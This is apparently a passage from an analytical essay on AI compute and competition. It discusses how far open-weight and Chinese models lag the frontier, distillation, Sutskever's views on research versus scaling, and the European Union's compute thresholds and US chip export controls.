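| Best open-weight and best closed models, overall | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| Chinese and US models, overall | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | since 2023 |
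| Best open-weight and best closed models, cyber skills | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

The overall figures for open models and for Chinese models both come from Epoch AI and use an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. The third figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The British government's AI institute found a similar gap of four to seven months in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

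These figures probably understate the gap. Second Thoughts puts the Chinese lag at about eight months, because Chinese models tend to do better on benchmarks than in everyday use. The comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were working with Mythos, a model the company offered to outsiders only for cybersecurity.

The gap also changes over time. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory finds something new and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. Even with an average lag of a few months, followers may therefore take longer to copy the next breakthrough.

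Followers keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. When DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent. About 4 billion tokens of such text can be enough, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to train V3. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and another Chinese company, Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models, and says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges.

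Epoch AI examined whether such methods could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. It estimated that distillation might reduce the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably not ten. Distilled models often contain less factual knowledge, and a follower still has to do some of its own training to produce a model that reasons well. Copying ideas gives followers a limited advantage because the leaders can copy them too, especially when the followers publish their models. Epoch AI acknowledges that its evidence is patchy, but its conclusion fits the followers' persistent lag.

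For many customers the lag matters little. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), most corporate work does not need the smartest model available, and in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. Most people who use Claude do not go through OpenRouter, though, so the ranking exaggerates the Chinese share of the market. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so widespread use of their models has not yet given them the income to pay for frontier models of their own.

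### Sutskever's case for ideas

Sutskever, who had stressed conviction in 2020, now thinks ideas are scarce. He told Patel in November 2025 that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Companies loved scaling, he said, because it was "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". They could expect more computing and text to produce a better model, but they could not order researchers to make a breakthrough.

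Everyone then did the same thing, he said, until there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". Text for pre-training is running out. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything, partly because models still generalise dramatically worse than people. He also argued that testing a new idea does not require the biggest computer in the world. AlexNet ran on two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

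If Sutskever is right, the risky choice is now to pay for research instead of another large run. The debt behind Anthropic's expansion partly supports this, since lenders who accept 5.75 percent do not think they are taking a large risk. But Sutskever also had an interest in the argument, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals, and he was explaining why that was enough. Patel objected that the transformer became important only after people had tested it at increasingly large scales, and that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that large companies divide their computing among many projects and products.

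Results since then have gone partly against Sutskever. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. Heavy spending clearly kept improving models in 2025. Sutskever had not quite said that it would stop doing so, and he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, The Decoder (2025) reports.

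The faster progress also came from an idea, which supports Sutskever's view, but the idea came from OpenAI, one of the companies with the most computing. Epoch AI points out that scaling laws and modern language models also came from companies with the most computing. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is because the most valuable methods bring larger gains at larger scales, and so benefit developers with more computing.

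His claim that something is missing has held up better. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Small laboratories may well find what is missing, but they would probably need a partner with a very large computer to turn it into a frontier model.

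### Universities and smaller countries

No university can pay for a frontier training run. Optimists argue that universities do not need to, because the most important ideas began with small experiments and academics can study open-weight models in detail. They can also copy some breakthroughs quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

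An academic group with little computing power may discard a method that works only at scale. It also depends on companies for open models, and those companies can stop releasing them. Leading American laboratories now publish few of their advances, so researchers in the United States rely heavily on Chinese models. Alibaba has shown signs of releasing fewer of its models openly, and Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, has moved away from them. Public money for computing would do more to help academics test methods at scale than to reduce their dependence on these companies, because even a generous grant would not pay to replace the models they now download for free.

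Smaller countries face a similar choice on a larger budget. A single large data centre now costs more than 10,000 times the French grant that paid for BLOOM. The argument against building a frontier model is that a country can download a Chinese model and adapt it. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) says such models offer 90 percent of the capabilities of American ones at a lower price.

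But a country still needs chips to run a model it has downloaded, and the software agents that businesses increasingly want use far more computing than chatbots do. Second Thoughts warns that access to computing may soon be a problem for every country, with chips as the "new oil" and the United States as a "one-country cartel". For most governments, securing enough chips to run good models therefore seems more realistic than training a frontier model.

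### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

The best argument for such a threshold is that it is simple and applies early. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, but nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. Because compute is expensive, the rule also applies mainly to rich companies rather than universities and small startups.

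Its critics can point to DeepSeek. V3 used about a third of the European threshold and R1 less than half, although R1 came close to a leading American model on some tests. The problem gets worse as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then over three years it falls by a factor of

2^(36 ÷ 8.4) ≈ 20.

A model just under the threshold could then be as good as one that would have needed 20 times the threshold three years earlier. Lowering the threshold to keep up would cover many more small developers. Distillation makes the problem worse because a model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model it learned from.

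A threshold is therefore better at identifying who will reach a new ability first than at limiting who eventually has it. Knowing who will be first can still be useful. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. If a government tests the leading closed models for such skills, it may get about six months to prepare before anyone can download a model that has them. After that, it cannot rely on the developer's safeguards, because users can remove them from an open-weight model.

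### Export controls on chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Amodei supports these controls, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposes them. Both have commercial reasons, since Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

The case for the controls rests on the importance of compute. If a laboratory cannot make up for having a tenth of its rivals' computing power, limiting its chips limits what it can build and how many people can use the result. Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on Chinese chips and has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

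Huang argues that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually leave the United States with less influence. Second Thoughts replies that China has been pursuing that goal for years and would continue either way. A stronger objection is that the controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip in which Nvidia had slowed the links between processors to comply with the rules, and its engineers wrote software to compensate. Chinese companies can also smuggle chips, rent them abroad or distil American models, and a shortage gives them a reason to find more efficient methods.

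Supporters of chip controls can say that China's lag of about seven months would have been shorter without them, and opponents can say that it is too short to justify them. The next few years should be more informative, because American companies are now building data centres on a scale that China cannot yet match. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in that time. If Chinese laboratories stay within a few months anyway, the case for relying on chip controls will look much weaker.
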